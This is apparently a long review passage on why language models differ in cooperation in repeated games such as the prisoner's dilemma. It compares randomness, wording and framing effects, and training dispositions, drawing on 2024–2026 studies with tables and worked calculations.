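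The newest commercial models may not let users set the temperature. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) reports that two GPT-6 models and two Claude 5.5 models rejected a request for temperature zero, while Google's Gemini models accepted it and ignored it. A stated temperature can also be a poor guide to how much a model's behavior varies. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro behaved almost identically in every run at temperature 0.7 until its top-p setting was changed too. The paper also counted the different sequences of actions each model produced in five attempts at a question. Llama 3.1 70B averaged 2.3 at temperature zero, more than GPT-5's 1.6 at 0.7, so setting models to the same temperature evidently doesn't make them equally random.

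Temperature-zero results are also hard to interpret even when they are perfectly stable. Suppose one model's logit for cooperation is 0.02 above its logit for defection, and another model's is 0.02 below. At temperature 1.0 they cooperate 50.5 and 49.5 per cent of the time, and nobody would call them different. At temperature zero, if rounding does not interfere, the first always cooperates and the second never does. Running each model 400 times adds no information, because every run of a given model produces the same result.

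### When a player should randomise

Randomness can be useful in some games, and the best mix of moves isn't always half and half, as it is in matching pennies. In the game of snowdrift, cooperating is better if the other player defects, and defecting is better if the other player cooperates. Suppose both players get 3 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 1. If the other player cooperates with probability $p$, cooperating earns $3p + (1-p)$ on average and defecting earns $5p$. These are equal when $p$ is one third, so if both players cooperate at random a third of the time, neither can gain by changing strategy. A model that cooperated in about 33 per cent of one-shot snowdrift games might therefore be playing well, and its variation from run to run would be part of its strategy.

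*Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* used a game based on an old Chinese story about a horse race to test whether models recognise such situations. Each player has seven horses with speeds from 1 to 7 and uses each horse once over seven rounds. The faster horse wins a point, and equal horses split it. Choosing at random among the remaining horses is an equilibrium, because every plan has the same expected result against an opponent who does this. Models are poor at producing random choices by themselves, so in every round the program drew a horse at random and suggested it to the model, which could randomise simply by accepting.

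The test covered five models from 2025, with ten tournaments for each pair. One prompt included the horse-race story and encouraged clever strategies, another gave only the rules, and a third stated that random choice was the equilibrium. A statistical score compared how well the moves fit two assumptions, that the model was following the random suggestions and that it was ignoring them.

The two weaker models, GPT-4.1 mini and ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro, mostly ignored the suggestions whatever the prompt said. Doubao kept playing its fastest horse early even when this failed. The stronger models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, accepted the suggestions much more often when the prompt stated the equilibrium and the opponent was also a strong model. Against weak opponents they chose their own horses, which makes sense because predictable opponents can be exploited. With the story prompt,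 o4-mini first guessed correctly that random play was the equilibrium but rejected that answer after further reasoning.

Ten tournaments per pair is a small sample, and the score would not detect a model that varied its choices without using the suggestions. Still, even the stronger models randomised reliably only after being given the answer, so the results give little reason to think that models' run-to-run variation in other games is deliberate.

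### Erratic play within a game

If a model's choices are mostly random, they should vary randomly from one round to the next. Two experiments by overlapping teams at Northeastern University can be used to check this. Both used the same four open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and tested whether play becomes steadier when the players can message each other. The messages are free and non-binding, which economists call cheap talk.

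In *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (February 2026), Lorè and Heydari had pairs of identical models play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas at temperature 0.8, without telling them how many rounds there would be. They ran 100 games for each model in each of six settings, including a neutral one and stories about business or international relations. In half of the conditions, each player sent one sentence before every choice. For each condition, the researchers averaged the cooperation rate in every round, fitted a smooth curve through the ten averages, and measured the typical distance between the averages and the curve. This score is 0 if cooperation stayed level or changed smoothly, and higher if it jumped around.

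Messages significantly reduced the score in 17 of the 24 combinations of model and setting. The score fell most for Qwen 2.5 7B in the business setting, from 0.408 to 0.005. Falcon 3 7B and Gemma 2 9B were already fairly steady and improved less. In larger networks of 50 players, full-sentence messages had little or no effect, and one-word messages sometimes made play less stable.

Chance cannot account for scores as high as Qwen's, although Lorè and Heydari describe messages as suppressing random fluctuations. Each average covers 200 players. If each player chose independently by tossing a coin, the average would typically vary by only about 0.035 on this scale. An average that jumps by ten times as much means that players in separate games were changing their moves in the same rounds. Falcon's and Gemma's scores were mostly much closer to what chance would produce.

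The experiment at temperature zero supports the same conclusion. Without messages, Qwen and Granite 3.3 8B had the same high score, 0.5236, in 11 of their 12 conditions. Messages lowered it to zero in nine of those and close to zero in the other two. In the social setting, however, messages made Falcon's steady play erratic, raising its score from 0 to 0.428. Since these games used no sampling, the moves varied for some reason other than chance.

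*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, September 2026) added three more games and ran 19,200 pairs of players, again for ten rounds at temperature 0.8. This time it measured how often each player switched its move from one round to the next. Averaged over all models, games and settings, players switched 63.8 per cent of the time without messages and 18.9 per cent with them.

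These are the switching rates in the prisoner's dilemma and in a game called harmony, where cooperating is best for each player whatever the other does:

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma, no messages | Prisoner's dilemma, messages | Harmony, no messages | Harmony, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.2% | 13.1% | 99.8% | 9.3% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 95.2% | 23.6% | 92.7% | 15.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 44.0% | 21.5% | 13.4% | 11.0% |
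| Falcon 3 7B | 52.3% | 35.5% | 27.9% | 24.1% |

A player that draws each move independently, cooperating with probability $p$, switches with probability $2p(1-p)$, which peaks at one half when $p$ is one half. Qwen and Granite switched far more often than that, so they cannot have been choosing independently at random each round. Without messages, 91.5 per cent of Qwen's players switched at every opportunity, which a player flipping a fair coin would do about once in 512 tries. Their play was erratic in that it served no purpose, but two rounds were enough to predict the rest.

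The players were not retaliating either. In most of the perfectly alternating pairs in the harmony game, both players made the same move and then switched together. Two players using tit-for-tat would keep making the same move once they had both made it. The pattern would fit a simple tendency not to repeat the last letter, but confirming this would require varying how the prompt presents past moves, which Lorè and colleagues did not do.

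Falcon and Gemma are different because their switching rates are mostly below one half, which makes independent random choice at least possible. Falcon's 52.3 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma is close to what coin-tossing would give. Messages significantly reduced switching in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting, but they helped Falcon and Gemma less, and all five significant increases came from these two models in social or team settings.

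The September experiment does find some real uncertainty inside the models. The researchers took records of games with messages, changed or removed the latest message, and calculated how likely the model would be to switch. If $p_t$ is the probability of cooperating in round $t$, the chance that two independent draws in neighbouring rounds differ is

$$(p_{t+1}-p_t)^2 + p_t(1-p_t) + p_{t+1}(1-p_{t+1})$$

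The squared term measures how far the model's tendency moves between rounds, and the other terms measure how random its choice is within each round. For Qwen, the partner's message lowered expected switching by 12.9 points, and 8.7 of those points came from less random choices within rounds. Irrelevant text in the same place lowered expected switching by 7.4 points, so more than half of the message's immediate effect may have little to do with what the partner said. For Gemma and Granite, the partner's latest message had almost no immediate effect, and their steadier play probably built up over several rounds.

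An experiment's design can also make a model's habits look like chance. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found that several open models consistently favour certain action letters. This bias looks like a preference for cooperating or defecting if each letter always stands for the same action. But if the experimenter shuffles which letter stands for which action, as Affonso did, a model that always picks the same letter appears to cooperate at random half the time.

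### Gaps that survive hundreds of runs

The main objection to the randomness view is that many of the gaps between models persist as runs accumulate, while differences due to chance shrink. With 400 independent runs each, two identical models would rarely differ by more than 7 points. A gap of 70 points, like the one between the highest and lowest of Affonso's 25 models, would be about twenty standard errors. Llama 2 and Llama 3 also remained far apart when Fontana and colleagues repeated each game 100 times.

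Unequal temperatures could sustain a gap between two models' cooperation rates, but an experimenter can often test this by running both models at several temperatures. When a model chooses between two moves with a single token, raising the temperature moves its cooperation rate towards 50 per cent but never past it. If one model cooperates in 5 per cent of 400 such runs and another in 75 per cent, their logits must favour different moves, which random sampling cannot have caused.

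## The view that the differences come from wording and framing

A gap between two models that persists over hundreds of runs shows only that their logits favour different moves on the prompt the experimenter used. With different instructions, the same models might agree or swap places. On this view, a cooperation rate depends on the prompt as much as on the model, so the claim that GPT cooperates more than Mistral is incomplete unless it specifies the prompt.

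An obvious objection is that Buscemi and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Mistral Large the same instructions, so wording can't explain why they differed. The reply is that models may respond differently to the same words. For a single choice, the gap between the logits for cooperating and defecting can be written as

$$\ell_{m,p} = a_m + b_p + c_{m,p}$$

where $a_m$ is the general leaning of model $m$, $b_p$ is the push that prompt $p$ gives to every model, and $c_{m,p}$ is the extra push that this prompt gives to this model. If $c$ is always zero, the difference between two models is the same under every prompt, and any prompt will do for comparing them. If $c$ is large, the difference changes from prompt to prompt and may change sign. The wording view needs $c$ to be large, so the most useful experiments rewrite the prompt for several models at once.

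### Cover stories in older models

*Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure versus contextual framing* (Lorè and Heydari, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMA-2 on the prisoner's dilemma, snowdrift, harmony and stag hunt games. In the stag hunt, both players do best by cooperating, but a player who cooperates alone does badly. To vary the framing, the paper set each game in five stories: a summit between heads of state, a meeting between two company chiefs, talks about a joint environmental commitment, two colleagues competing for a promotion, and two friends looking for a compromise.

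GPT-3.5's choices depended much more on the story than on the game. GPT-4's choices depended mostly on the payoffs, although it distinguished only roughly between types of game. LLaMA-2 distinguished between them more finely, but the story still had some effect on its choices. The story's effect therefore varied across the three models, which is consistent with a large $c$.

All three models are now old, but newer models have reacted strongly to changes much smaller than a new story. GPT-4's weaker response to stories may therefore not mean that the problem fades as models improve.

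### The same persona as prose, bullets and a table

In their robustness audit, published in May 2026, Ye and colleagues tested four more recent models in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, with 30 games per condition at temperature 0.3. Every prompt included a persona, a short description of the player that told the model to maximise its long-term payoff, look for patterns to exploit, adjust its strategy and stay competitive. The researchers wrote this persona as a paragraph, a bulleted list and a two-column table. When two copies of a model played each other, both received the same version.

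In a fuller analysis in October, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, the same team (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reported that GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2 per cent of its decisions with the paragraph and 23.0 per cent with the bullet points. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop is 62 to 88 percentage points. The May audit gave almost the same figure but, unlike the October analysis, did not correct for the number of comparisons.

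These are the changes in cooperation for all four models, in percentage points (the figures marked "about" follow from the others by subtraction):

| Change of layout | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph to bullets | −75.2 | −77.7 | about −36 | about −1 |
| Bullets to table | +74.0 | +63.3 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
| Paragraph to table | about −1 | about −14 | −36.0 | −7.7 |

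GPT-5.2's low cooperation with the bulleted list can't be mainly due to the list's emphasis on competing. The paragraph only mentions competitiveness at the end of a sentence, while the list makes it a separate instruction, and that could plausibly make a model more aggressive. But the table differs from the list almost only in layout. It has the same four instructions, word for word, and adds only row labels such as "Goal" and "Style", yet GPT-5.2 cooperated 74 points more with the table than with the list.

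Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, cooperated about equally when given the list or the table, and much less than when given the paragraph. It may have responded to the small changes in wording or to the loss of ordinary sentences. DeepSeek V3.2's behavior hardly changed with the layout. No general rule such as "bullet points make models selfish" fits all four models, which is good evidence that the effect of a layout depends on the model.

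### How a game enlarges a change in wording

Part of the 75-point drop comes from the two players, both given the reworded prompt, reacting to each other. Ye and colleagues also had each model play against four simple programs: tit-for-tat, random choice, constant cooperation and constant defection. Against these programs, changing the paragraph to bullets moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27 points on average. The same change moved Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation by about 32 points against the programs and 78 against a copy of itself, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7 and 36. For DeepSeek V3.2, the effect was smaller against a copy, at 1 point compared with about 10 against the programs, so the model is somewhat sensitive to layout even though it appears stable against a copy.

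A repeated game can amplify the effect of a change in wording, just as it amplifies the effect of a random defection. Suppose both players use grim trigger and a rewording raises each player's chance of an unprovoked defection from 2 to 10 per cent per choice. The chance of getting through ten rounds without a defection falls from $0.98^{20}$, or 67 per cent, to $0.90^{20}$, or 12 per cent. The share of games that stay cooperative therefore falls by 55 points, although the chance of defection in each choice rises by only 8.

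However, the comparison between programs and copies has a problem. Against the program that always cooperates, a player gets 3 points for cooperating and 5 for defecting. In the May audit, GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points more per round against this program with the table than with the paragraph. This is the largest possible difference, so it must have cooperated in practically every round with the paragraph and defected in practically every round with the table, including the first. Yet the October figures imply that it cooperated about 97 per cent of the time with the table against a copy of itself. A player that defects in the first of ten rounds can cooperate at most 90 per cent of the time. The same prompt should lead to similar first moves against both opponents, because neither has done anything yet. Either the two set-ups differed in something besides the opponent, or the runs are not fully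 comparable, and this may explain some of the apparent enlargement.

Changing how the record of past rounds was presented had much less effect than changing the persona. Ye and colleagues showed the record as a table or as sentences, with or without a statistical summary. The largest difference between any two versions was 6.2 points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.0 for DeepSeek V3.2. For Gemini 2.5 Flash it was 13.8 points, but this was not statistically significant because its results varied so much between games, so it is weak evidence either way about whether presentation affects Gemini.

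### A generous player becomes a conditional one

A rewording can also change how a model responds to being exploited without changing the overall impression it gives. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* compares two sets of instructions for GPT-4o playing a sequential prisoner's dilemma. One was the text given to human participants in an earlier experiment, and the other was a machine-optimised version of it. In each of 50 sessions for each of six sets of payoffs, GPT-4o stated what it would do as first mover and how it would answer each possible move as second mover.

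| GPT-4o's choice | Instructions written for people | Machine-optimised instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates as first mover | 95% | 97% |
| Cooperates after the other player cooperates | 95% | 98% |
| Cooperates after the other player defects | 95% | 2% |

GPT-4o seems to cooperate unconditionally with the first set of instructions, so anyone could exploit it, but with the second set it cooperates with cooperators and punishes defectors. People in the earlier experiment cooperated after a defection only 6 per cent of the time, so GPT-4o seems either far more forgiving than people or about as forgiving, depending on the prompt.

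In some versions of this game, the second mover gave up few points by forgiving a defection. With one set of payoffs, cooperating after a defection gives the second mover 10 points instead of 15 and raises the other player's score from 15 to 90. A player who cared about the total might accept that. But the payoffs were the same under both sets of instructions, so a concern for the total can't explain why GPT-4o cooperated after a defection under one set and not the other. GPT-4o may also have misread the third question in the human instructions, so its answer may not have reflected generosity. Its estimate of the chance that another player would cooperate after a defection changed from 57 per cent with the first set of instructions to 33 per cent with the second.

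The paper describes GPT-4o's behaviour under the two versions of the instructions as qualitatively similar. This is fair for six of the seven measures across its three games, none of which moved by more than 4 points. The seventh, which shows whether a player can be exploited, moved by 93 points. Because the comparison replaced all the instructions at once, it doesn't show which words caused the change.

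### Moral and risky descriptions of one game

The changes so far were meant to preserve the content, but Ye and colleagues also changed the description of the game while keeping its payoffs. One version named the prisoner's dilemma and called the moves "cooperate" and "defect". A second, moral version called them cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person. A third described cooperation as safer but vulnerable, and defection as riskier with a potentially higher reward.

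The largest gap between two descriptions of the game was 19.3 points for GPT-5.2, 8.8 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 3.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash's 9.0-point gap was not statistically significant. In GPT-5.2, the moral description generally produced more cooperation than the other two. DeepSeek was slightly more sensitive to the description of the game than to the layout of the persona, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were far more sensitive to the layout.

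It is too early to conclude that layout matters more than framing in general, because the researchers varied the description only with the paragraph persona. GPT-5.2 already cooperated almost all the time with that persona. A moral description could hardly raise that rate, so most of the 19 points probably came from the risk description lowering it. With the bullet-point persona, GPT-5.2 cooperated only 23 per cent of the time, so a moral description could have raised the rate much more.

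The descriptions also differ in several ways at once. The moral version changes the option labels and leaves out the name of the game, so its effect could come from the moral tone, from the word "exploit", or from the absence of a name that might prompt the model to recall textbook advice about the prisoner's dilemma. An experiment could separate these by pairing the moral story with neutral labels such as J and F, and the plain story with moral labels.

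The risk version is also misleading, because defecting is the safer move. A player who defects always gets at least 1 point in a round, while a player who cooperates may get nothing. A model that believed the description would be acting on bad advice, which is different from being influenced by a story.

### Multiplying the payoffs

A good test of sensitivity to wording would use a change that no points-maximising player could have a reason to care about. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number comes close. If one option is worth more than another, it is still worth more after both values are multiplied by $\lambda$:

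$$u(x) > u(y) \iff \lambda u(x) > \lambda u(y), \quad \lambda > 0$$

The same holds for averages over uncertain outcomes, so no best response or equilibrium changes. Game theory therefore predicts no effect, as long as the player cares only about the stated payoffs.

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested this prediction with five models and ten multipliers, from 0.01 to 1,000. They used the standard *FAIRGAME* prisoner's dilemma with ten announced rounds, presented as a criminal interrogation. At the smallest scale, its penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10 became 0, 0.02, 0.06 and 0.1. The experiment covered five languages and both cooperative and selfish personas, and came to 10,000 games between copies of the same model. These are the lowest and highest cooperation rates that each model reached across the ten scales:

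| Model | Lowest | Highest | Range in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% | 24.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% | 19.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% | 49.4% | 9.5 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% | 63.6 |

The highest of ten rates will always exceed the lowest, even if the scale makes no difference. Han and colleagues therefore shuffled the scale labels among the games 2,000 times to see how often chance alone would produce a range as large as the one observed. This never happened for four of the models and happened about four times for Claude Haiku 4.5. The effect on Claude is probably real but small, and the effect on Grok is very large.

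Across all the scales, Grok had both the lowest and the highest cooperation rates of the five models. It was therefore the least cooperative model at one scale and the most cooperative at another. An experimenter who had tested only one of these scales would have had 200 games per model and a statistically convincing ranking, but no sign that multiplying the penalties could reverse it.

The GPT and Mistral families show a milder version of this. Huynh and colleagues found that GPT-4o defected more as the numbers got smaller, while Mistral Large defected more as they got larger. In the newer experiment, GPT-5.4 Nano also cooperated less at small scales, but the experiment included no Mistral model for comparison.

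Averaging over models hides most of these effects, because some models became more cooperative as others became less so. The combined cooperation rate of the five models changed by only 15.4 points, while the rates of three individual models changed by more.

Most of the large changes happened when the numbers were small. This may be because a model treats a penalty of 0.02 as negligible, as a person might, or because it handles unusual decimals badly, since they break into tokens differently from whole numbers. Han and colleagues consider both explanations, along with the companies' post-training and the parts of the prompt that don't change with the payoffs, but their design can't separate them.

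*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* tested a different model, GPT-4o, and raised the stated value of a point from 50 cents to 5,000 dollars without changing the numbers of points. First-mover cooperation fell only from 97 to 95 per cent, which suggests that the notation may matter more than the stakes. But GPT-4o was already cooperating nearly all the time, and imaginary dollars may not count as stakes.

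The multiplier also changed how models responded to a persona. Each player's prompt said that the player was either cooperative or selfish. When no penalty exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish. At larger multipliers, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite switched to cooperating more when told they were cooperative, by 21 and 22 points. Qwen3 never switched, and at larger multipliers it cooperated 68 points more when told it was selfish.

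The interrogation story may partly explain this. A "cooperative" suspect could be one who helps the police, which in the classic story means betraying the other prisoner. This would not explain why two models changed direction with the size of the penalties, but it shows how a persona and a framing that are each clear alone can become ambiguous together.

### Prompt language

The models' sensitivity to the multiplier depended on the language of the prompt. Within every model, the range of cooperation across the ten scales was about twice as large in some languages as in others. Four of the five models were most sensitive in English. The language with the most cooperation differed between models.

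This is weaker evidence about language than it seems, because the prompts are not exact translations of one another. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the Arabic and Chinese versions list penalties but include an instruction to maximise a reward. A model that followed that instruction literally might try to get the largest number, which here is the worst penalty. A difference between Chinese and English could therefore come from the language, the contradictory instruction, or both. For this reason, the researchers treat the five versions as separate prompts and do not draw conclusions about culture.

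The comparisons across multipliers are less affected, because each language's prompt has the same wording at every multiplier. But the researchers kept the templates identical to the *FAIRGAME* files, so earlier language comparisons that used those files may have the same flaw.

The option labels are also a problem, because Option A always means defection in this experiment. Some models favour particular labels regardless of their meaning, as Sobotka and colleagues found with letters. This habit might be stronger in one language than in another, which would look like a difference in willingness to cooperate. Correcting the two faulty templates and swapping the labels in half of the games would remove both problems with fairly little work.

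### Results that survive rewording

Some findings hold across different wordings. Akata and colleagues varied their prompt, including the cover story, and found that GPT-4's main patterns of behaviour stayed the same. It still never cooperated again after a single defection by its partner in the prisoner's dilemma, and it still failed to take turns with its partner in the battle of the sexes.

One reason may be the choice of model, since GPT-4 was also the model least influenced by stories in the 2024 comparison. Another may be the measure the researchers used. A cooperation rate over ten rounds depends on the model's rule and on how soon a player defects, so a small change in opening moves can alter the rate a great deal even if the model follows the rule "never forgive" throughout. If the measure is part of the explanation, researchers would get more stable results by reporting how a model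 responds to each pattern of earlier moves than by reporting one overall rate.

That advice has limits, because GPT-4o's answer to a defection is such a response, and it went from 95 to 2 per cent when the instructions changed. A robustness check covers only the changes that somebody thought to try. GPT-5.2 would have looked reasonably stable if Ye and colleagues had varied only the format of the game record, or if they had compared only the paragraph with the table, and only in games between two copies of GPT-5.2. Yet the same change of layout lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's figure by 36 points, and it turned GPT-5.2 from cooperation to defection against the program that always cooperates.

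### Whether a framing effect is a mistake

A player with one fixed set of values can cooperate with a friend and defect against a business rival. Suppose the player values each of the other player's points at $\alpha$ times one of its own. With the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs, if the other player cooperates, cooperating is worth $3 + 3\alpha$ and defecting is worth 5, so cooperating is better when $\alpha$ is above 2/3. If the other player defects, cooperating is worth $5\alpha$ and defecting is worth $1 + \alpha$, so cooperating is better when $\alpha$ is above 1/4. A player with an $\alpha$ of 0.8 for friends and 0.1 for rivals will therefore always cooperate when the story describes the other player as a friend and always defect when it describes a rival, with the same values and reasoning in both cases.

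This defence is weaker when the prompt tells the model what to value. All three of Ye and colleagues' game descriptions state that the goal is to maximise the player's own points or payoff, which sets $\alpha$ to zero. A model that becomes kinder because the text mentions fairness is arguably not following those instructions.

Even so, a description can carry useful information about the other player. This makes no difference to a player who wants only points in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but it matters a lot in a repeated game, where cooperating early is worthwhile if the other player is likely to cooperate in return. When both players have read the same moral description, each has some reason to expect more cooperation from the other. A model could therefore cooperate more under the moral description just to score more points. The May audit found higher average payoffs under that description,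 which fits this explanation.

The effect of bullet points can't be defended in the same way. Ye and colleagues make roughly this distinction when they classify the description of the game as relevant to a claim about cooperation, and the format of the persona and of the game record as irrelevant. When a result changes with the description, the researcher should say which description it applies to, but a result that changes with the format is not yet established.

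Wording can therefore explain why a model appears friendly in one experiment and hostile in another, and even why two models swap rankings. But it can't explain why the same bullet points lowered GPT-5.2's cooperation by 75 points and DeepSeek V3.2's by about one. Both models received the same text, so the difference must come from how their weights, which are the product of training, respond to it.

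## The view that training gives each model a disposition

The disposition view holds that training gives each model a general tendency to favour certain kinds of move. If so, a model that cooperates more than another in one game should usually do so in other games and with other wordings. In the formula from the previous section, the model's general leaning $a_m$ would be large compared with $c_{m,p}$, its own reaction to a particular prompt. In a weak sense, training explains every case in which two models read the same text and favour different moves, because it produced their weights. But it could have left each model with unrelated reactions to particular prompts and no general tendency.

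### Twenty-five models in the same games

The main evidence comes from Affonso, who tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games and published the results in April 2026. Every model had the same instructions and ran at a temperature of 1.0. Affonso randomised the letters labelling the options, so a bias towards one letter can't easily be mistaken for a tendency to cooperate. Ten of the games measure cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games and a dinner where everyone chooses a cheap or an expensive dish and splits the bill.

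Across these ten games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated most and GPT-5 Nano least. The table gives the results for nine of the models, including how often each cooperated immediately after its opponent cooperated or defected. The last column is calculated from Affonso's counts and covers the opponents' moves in rounds one to nine.

| Model | Cooperation rate | After the opponent cooperates | After the opponent defects | Opponents' cooperation |
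|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% | 62% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% | 67.2% | 18.3% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.4% | 64.8% | 4.8% | 66% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 68.5% | 5.1% | 50% |
| Ministral 14B | 37.5% | 48.3% | 24.1% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 14.3% | 22.2% | 37% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | 10.5% | 2.8% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 31% |

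The models were much more alike in other kinds of games. In coordination games, all 25 scored between 0.62 and 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, and their competitiveness scores were between 0.28 and 0.38. Affonso's explanation is that all developers train on text with much the same mathematics and logic, which teaches every model to play competently, while each developer's post-training shapes cooperation. But some of this agreement would appear anyway, because when both players gain by matching, a kind player and a selfish one want the same thing, and a difference in their values has little chance to show. The agreement still makes it less likely that GPT-5 Nano rarely cooperates just because it can't follow the rules of a game.

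Trust games partly support the idea of a general tendency. In these games, one player sends money, which is tripled, and hopes the other will return some of it. GPT-5 Nano had the lowest trust score of the 25 models, at 0.03, and Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest, at 0.66. But Llama 3.3 70B, one of the less cooperative models, scored 0.59, slightly above the average for Anthropic's models. Cooperative models also did not demand smaller shares when bargaining. A model's cooperation rate therefore gives some indication of how it will behave in other games, but it does not measure general kindness.

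### Reciprocity and the Mistral model

Ministral 14B, the only Mistral model in the experiment, cooperated about as often as Claude Haiku 4.5 but played very differently. Haiku's cooperation rate had a standard deviation of 39 points across games, which is what happens when many games are nearly all cooperation or nearly all defection. Ministral's standard deviation was 18.6 points, not far from the roughly 15 points expected over ten rounds from a player that cooperated at random 37.5 per cent of the time. Ministral's play wasn't completely random, since it cooperated twice as often after cooperation as after defection, but it responded to its opponents much less than Haiku did.

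Affonso sorted the models into types using these two conditional rates. Claude Opus 4.6 is a "strict reciprocator", close to tit-for-tat. Gemini 3 Flash is a "grudge-holder", which Affonso links to grim trigger because it almost never cooperates after a defection. But a low rate of cooperation after defection can't distinguish grim trigger from tit-for-tat, because both defect immediately after a defection. They differ only once the opponent returns to cooperating. Affonso's own cut-offs would also make GPT-4.1 a grudge-holder, since it cooperated 72.2 per cent of the time after cooperation and 1.5 per cent after defection, but the paper lists it as a strict reciprocator. The types are useful descriptions, but they don't divide the models neatly by company.

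### The last round

Affonso told the models in advance how many rounds they would play. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54 per cent of the time in round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated at almost the same rate in both rounds, 56 and 57 per cent. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round.

Affonso suggests that Claude models treat cooperation as valuable in itself, while Gemini models use it to build a reputation that they exploit at the end. But Affonso acknowledges that the experiment can't rule out another explanation, that Opus 4.6 may have kept responding to its opponent's last move without taking into account that the game was about to end. Other models also complicate the link between behaviour and company. GPT-4.1's cooperation rate dropped from 47 to 1.5 per cent in the last round, much like Gemini 3 Pro's. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate dropped from 61 to 32 per cent, whereas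 that of its successor, Sonnet 4.6, stayed at 59 per cent.

In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (January 2026), Pal, Mallela and colleagues had five models play one another for ten rounds. All five always cooperated when the prompt said there would be at least ten rounds. When it said exactly ten, GPT-5 defected in the last round of every game, while Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B still cooperated throughout. Those four could have gained points without risk by defecting in the last round. None of the five defected earlier, so none applied backward induction to the whole game.

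GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds and then defected, whereas GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated in Affonso's games. The prompts and opponents differed, but it is hard to see a single GPT-5 disposition in these results.

### Opponents and the gap between large and small models

Affonso used two designs. In the first, 16 mostly cheaper models played against fixed strategies, copies of themselves and one another, with five trials for each combination. In the second, nine frontier models played only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, with one trial for each combination. Four of these nine, the largest Claude models, cooperated between 69.0 and 71.5 per cent of the time. Each figure has a margin of error of about 7 or 8 points, so it is partly luck that they are so close.

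The more serious problem is that the two groups faced different opponents. A model that reciprocates will cooperate more when its opponents do. If opponents cooperate in a share $q$ of rounds, and a model cooperates at rate $c$ after cooperation and $d$ after defection, its cooperation rate after the first round is

$$r = qc + (1-q)d$$

Most of the reported 32-point gap in cooperation between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 could come from their opponents, though Affonso takes it as a sign that Anthropic's training makes more capable models more cooperative. Opus's opponents cooperated 72 per cent of the time and Haiku's only 50 per cent. If Opus had faced the same mix of moves as Haiku, it would have cooperated about 49 per cent of the time, compared with Haiku's 37 per cent, a gap of 12 points.

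The same calculation changes the comparison between GPT and Mistral. GPT-5.4's reported cooperation rate is 11 points higher than Ministral's, but it would be only about 4 points higher if both models had faced the moves that GPT-5.4 faced, and about 2 points lower if both had faced the moves that Ministral faced. GPT-4o Mini would also cooperate more than Claude Opus 4.6 if opponents cooperated less than 35 per cent of the time, because GPT-4o Mini cooperates more often after an opponent defects.

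This correction probably goes too far. A player using tit-for-tat cooperates with Opus because Opus cooperates, so Opus's own play caused some of its opponents' favourable moves. A better comparison would use only the games against fixed strategies, which both groups played.

Opus 4.6 would cooperate much more often than GPT-5 Nano whichever opponents they faced. If Opus had faced the same moves as Nano, it would still have cooperated about 32 per cent of the time, compared with about 1 per cent for Nano. Nano hardly ever cooperated even after its opponents had cooperated, so less friendly opponents can't explain its low rate.

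### Changes within one company

If each company's training gave its models a lasting character, successive models from the same company should play alike. Affonso's data allow several comparisons between models of the same type that took part in the same design:

| Line of models | Cooperation rates, oldest to newest |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Mini | GPT-4o 50.3%, GPT-4.1 38.5%, GPT-5 6.3% |
| OpenAI, Nano | GPT-4.1 15.1%, GPT-5 1.5% |
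| OpenAI, larger models | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 28.5%, Gemini 3 56.8% |
| Google, Pro | Gemini 3 56.2%, Gemini 3.1 35.7% |

OpenAI's small models became much less cooperative, while Google's Flash models became much more cooperative. The larger models showed no steady trend. GPT-5.4 cooperated more than twice as often as GPT-5.3, but Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated about 20 points less than Gemini 3 Pro.

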